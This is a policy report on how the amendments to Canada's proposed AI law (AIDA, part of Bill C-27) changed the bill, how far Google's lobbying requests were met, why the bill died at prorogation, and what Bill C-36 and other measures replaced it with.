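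Turnbull then asked which companies had adopted Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, and none said it had. Curran said Meta had asked to join and been told the code was only for Canadian companies. Amazon pointed to commitments it had made at the White House, while Google and Microsoft said they were focusing on a code the G7 countries were developing. Google had attended ISED's roundtable on the Canadian code five months earlier.

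## How the bill changed and why it died

The government tried to rewrite AIDA while the industry committee was still studying it. Champagne told the committee on 26 September 2023 which parts of C-27 he was willing to change, and two days later MPs asked for the drafts. He sent an overview on 3 October and the full text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November, with a guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). In his covering letter, he wrote that the most consistent request from stakeholders and parliamentarians had been for more clarity. The committee never voted on the proposed amendments.

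### Which systems AIDA would cover

The amendments would have put the definition of a high-impact system in the act itself, instead of leaving it to later regulations. A system would qualify if at least one of its intended uses fell within one of seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and with what priority;
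3. the use of biometric information to identify people, unless they had consented to an identity check, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation or ranking of content on online platforms, including search engines and social media;
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices that federal law already covered;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about people in cases before them;
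7. help for police officers in using their powers.

Cabinet could change the list by regulation. It would first have to consider how severe and widespread the adverse impacts were, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

ISED justified the fourth class mainly by the systems' effects on society, writing that content systems might not immediately affect anyone's health or livelihood but could still have broad effects on fairness and autonomy. However, none of the amendments changed AIDA's definition of harm, which covered only harm to individuals. Google would have had to assess the "adverse impacts" of its search ranking, but its duty to mitigate would have covered only individual harm and biased output, leaving out much of the influence on society that ISED had cited.

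### Duties for general-purpose systems

The bill as tabled had no separate rules for general-purpose systems. The amendments defined these as systems designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including purposes their developers had not foreseen. Google's Gemini would almost certainly have met this definition.

Before releasing such a system, a company would have had to set rules for its training data, assess foreseeable adverse impacts, mitigate the risks and test whether the mitigation worked. It would also have had to build in features for human oversight and hire a qualified third party to assess its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would have had to make its "best efforts" to ensure the public could identify the output as AI-generated, unaided or with free software. ISED chose that standard because watermarking,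 which embeds a detectable signal in AI output, was still unreliable.

Whoever ran the system would have had to investigate if they had reason to suspect that it had caused serious harm. If they confirmed the harm, they would have had to report it to the AI and Data Commissioner and shut the system down until they had put better safeguards in place. The same rules would have applied if safeguards against serious harm proved ineffective, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Companies whose systems were already on the market would have had extra time to comply, with the deadline to be set by regulations.

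One new duty applied to every kind of AI system. If a person could reasonably mistake a system for a human, its operator had to make sure the system promptly identified itself as AI.

### Developers and deployers

The tabled bill placed broadly the same duties on everyone responsible for a high-impact system, but the amendments divided those duties by role. Suppose Google supplied a machine learning model to a software firm, which used it to build a tool for ranking job applicants and sold the tool to a retailer. Google would have had to address bias in the model, set rules for its training data and write a "model card" describing it. The software firm would have had to assess and test the finished tool and write a manual. The retailer would have had to monitor the tool in use, keep people in charge of it and publish a plain-language description.

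This would have helped companies that supply AI to other businesses, because they would no longer have had to monitor products their customers ran. It would have helped less with Google Search, which Google both develops and operates. Google would also have had to meet the separate duties for general-purpose systems if it had offered the model as part of one.

### International alignment and enforcement

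The amendments brought AIDA's definition of an AI system closer to that of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. They also followed the EU's AI Act in applying most duties only once a system or model was on the market or in use, so companies would not have had to show compliance during research. Companies offering or running high-impact or general-purpose systems would have needed a written accountability framework, proportionate to their size and risks, that covered staff responsibilities, training and risk management.

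The commissioner would have taken over investigations from the minister, with new powers to enter business premises, test AI systems and copy data, if necessary by remote access. The minister could have asked for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds. These changes partly addressed the complaint that ISED could not both promote the AI industry and police it. But the commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order companies to fix or withdraw their systems.

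Meta's Rachel Curran told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the remote-access power had no precedent in liberal democracies and showed no concern for privacy. The text did limit the power, allowing the commissioner to enter a private system remotely only with the knowledge of the person in charge and only for as long as the audit required. But it did not require that person's consent, and the commissioner could demand personal and confidential business information.

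The amendments would also have let the commissioner order an audit on reasonable grounds to believe that a company was "likely to contravene" the act. The tabled bill required reasonable grounds to believe that the company had already done so. Patell may have been referring to this change when she objected to a test based on "a likelihood to contravene", but she was answering a question about fines, which the audit clause did not set. None of the AIDA amendments changed the maximum fines.

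### Google's requests compared with the amendments

| What Google asked for | What the minister proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to mitigate only material harm | No change to the definition of harm; a "serious harm" threshold for incident reports | Not met |
| Severity, probability and scale as factors in deciding what is high-impact | Severity and extent as factors when cabinet changes the list, but not for individual products | Partly met |
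| Duties in proportion to risk | Different regulations for different categories; accountability frameworks matched to size and risk | Partly met |
| Sector regulators applying the act | A central commissioner who could share information with sector regulators and assist them | Partly met |
| International standards as a way to show compliance | Closer alignment with the OECD and EU, but no clause accepting standards as proof | Partly met |
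| Consideration of the benefits lost by not using AI | No such factor | Not met |
| No "likelihood" test in enforcement | A new power to audit likely breaches | Contrary |

The table may understate Google's success. Patell testified for Google ten weeks after Champagne sent the full text of the amendments, and so had little reason to repeat any earlier requests they had already met. The table also omits two burdens the amendments added, the class covering search engines and the duties for general-purpose systems, because Google took no public position on them.

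### Who could have shaped the amendments

Google's testimony and its September 2024 contact with the innovation minister's office came too late to influence the amendments. But all six Google meetings on ISED's list took place before the October 2023 overview, the last four days before Champagne described his plans to the committee. This timing makes influence possible but is weak evidence of it, because many other organizations met the government in the same period and ISED had probably chosen most of the topics by then.

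Conservative MP Rick Perkins asked the companies whether they had proposed specific amendments in their meetings with the government. Microsoft's Amanda Craig said her company had. Patell said Google had "shared our concerns with the proposed text", but did not say that any amendment had resulted.

Nicole Foster of Amazon said the company had asked for clearer responsibilities for developers and deployers, and that she felt the amendment on this point was "a reflection of our comments". ISED's explanation partly supports her, since the department wrote that unnamed organizations developing AI had objected to being responsible for systems after deployment. Amazon may have been one of several companies making the same argument, and Foster had an interest in presenting its lobbying as constructive. She also said the government had not acted on Amazon's requests for a clearer line between high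 and low impact and for clearer criminal provisions.

Google stood to gain from the amendment Foster described, whether or not the company had asked for it. Other changes had different origins. ISED attributed the commissioner's stronger role to complaints about the minister's powers, and the human rights criteria for changing the list to feedback about AI's wider effects on society.

### The end in committee

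The committee began clause-by-clause study in spring 2024, starting with the privacy act. A dispute over the proposed privacy tribunal slowed its work. AIDA was in clause 39, near the end of the bill, and the committee never reached it.

On 6 January 2025, Governor General Mary Simon prorogued Parliament at the request of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who had announced he would resign. C-27 had been in committee for more than 20 months. Because the committee had not sent an amended version back to the House of Commons, AIDA's text was still the one Champagne had tabled in June 2022.

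### Why AIDA failed

The bill was a government priority, but it was still in committee after 20 months when prorogation ended it. This was partly because the government had combined a privacy law with an AI law. In October 2023 the committee asked for the full text of the privacy amendments first and agreed to wait for the AIDA amendments until its hearings turned to AI. The privacy act then stalled in clause-by-clause review, which held up AIDA too.

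AIDA and the privacy acts could have moved through Parliament separately, and MPs voted on them separately at second reading. A separate AI bill would have avoided the tribunal dispute but still faced many objections of its own. There is no evidence that Google wanted the legislation combined or split.

Parliament was also deadlocked from late September 2024, when a dispute over government documents about a green technology fund began to take up most of the House's time. Committees could still meet, so the dispute did not stop the industry committee from finishing its work, but it would have made passing the bill afterwards very difficult. Google had no evident part in the dispute.

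Black and colleagues put more weight on industry influence, though they do not argue that technology companies simply killed AIDA. In their account, the companies pushed for flexible, voluntary rules and a process that favoured industry, which produced a bill the public did not trust. The companies could then benefit whether a weak new law passed or an outdated one survived. Black and colleagues also argue that ISED's economic role made it a poor choice to oversee AI safety.

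Some evidence supports this account. John Weigelt of Microsoft told the industry committee that he chaired a working group, within a forum ISED had created, which was "wrestling with the language in the AIDA definitions". That is closer access than most of the public has. But all four companies testified that the government had not consulted them before tabling the bill, and the amendments included several provisions they opposed. Black and colleagues do not name Google in their discussion of AIDA or identify any company request that delayed the bill. Google's clearest public comment on timing was Patell's preference for working with international partners over moving quickly, which is consistent with Google being content to wait but also with it wanting better amendments.

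Civil society groups had their own reasons to oppose the bill. The Centre for Digital Rights called its report on C-27 "Not Fit for Purpose". Many critics objected that the government had drafted AIDA without a public consultation and sought people's views only afterwards. The Assembly of First Nations objected that the government had not properly consulted First Nations, whose rights and data the bill could affect. These objections were serious because amendments could improve the text but could not undo the lack of consultation before it, and they gave opposition MPs good reasons not to hurry. They concerned the government's conduct rather than Google's, and it is hard to tell how much they slowed the committee.

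Business objections to the text are better documented. Curran said that AIDA went well beyond the EU's AI Act and that high compliance costs might keep some products out of Canada. She said that large companies could afford to comply and that the bill would do more harm to Canada's own AI industry. Weigelt described an insurer that used AI only for the simplest 10% of its claims, and asked whether even that would count as high-impact.

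One of the weaker examples came from Perkins, who worried that software used by a seafood company in his riding to tell surf clams from scallops would count as a general-purpose system if the company sold it to others. It almost certainly would not under the proposed definition, because sorting shellfish is a single purpose in a single field. His complaint that the original bill left too much to regulations was stronger.

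The business objections clearly reached the MPs who would have voted on AIDA, and Google had some of the same objections. They probably made AIDA harder to pass. But they do not explain why the committee got stuck on the privacy tribunal, so the combined bill and slow committee progress better explain why AIDA died.

### What replaced the bill

Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party warned the companies in February 2024 that without C-27, Canada could wait five years or more for a law. After the April 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister. The government then split the subjects that C-27 had combined.

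The privacy part returned first, on 15 June 2026, when Solomon tabled Bill C-36, which would replace the private-sector privacy law with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026) write in *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* that the bill also continues the government's national AI strategy, *AI for All*. Stan (2026) reported in *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* that the bill would treat children's data as sensitive, let people have their data deleted and restrict surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set each customer's price.

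Accounts of the maximum fines under Bill C-36 differ. *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) gives $25 million or 5% of global revenue, while *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives $10 million or 3%. The CPPA had both levels, for different kinds of breach, and C-36 may have kept them.

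C-36 would also move enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety Commission. OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, objects on its campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* that cabinet would appoint the commission and that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Critics had made much the same complaint about putting AIDA's commissioner inside ISED. Solomon has defended the plan, promising a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*).

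According to Rijo, C-36 was still awaiting the fall session of Parliament in mid-September 2026. Parliament Audit expects that even if the bill passes, it will not take effect until around 2030.

The government's other AI measures are narrower than AIDA. In July 2026 it began consulting on the transparency of AI systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026). Champagne's amendments had also covered this subject and would have required AI systems to identify themselves. In September, Solomon said he had talked with his foreign counterparts about creating an organization for AI safety, BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports. Neither step is a general AI law or commits the government to reviving AIDA's duties for high-impact systems.

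Google's 2026 registration lists possible AI regulation, a subject broad enough to cover the transparency consultation or a future AI bill. If Google lobbies on C-36, or expects to, its registration must also name that bill.
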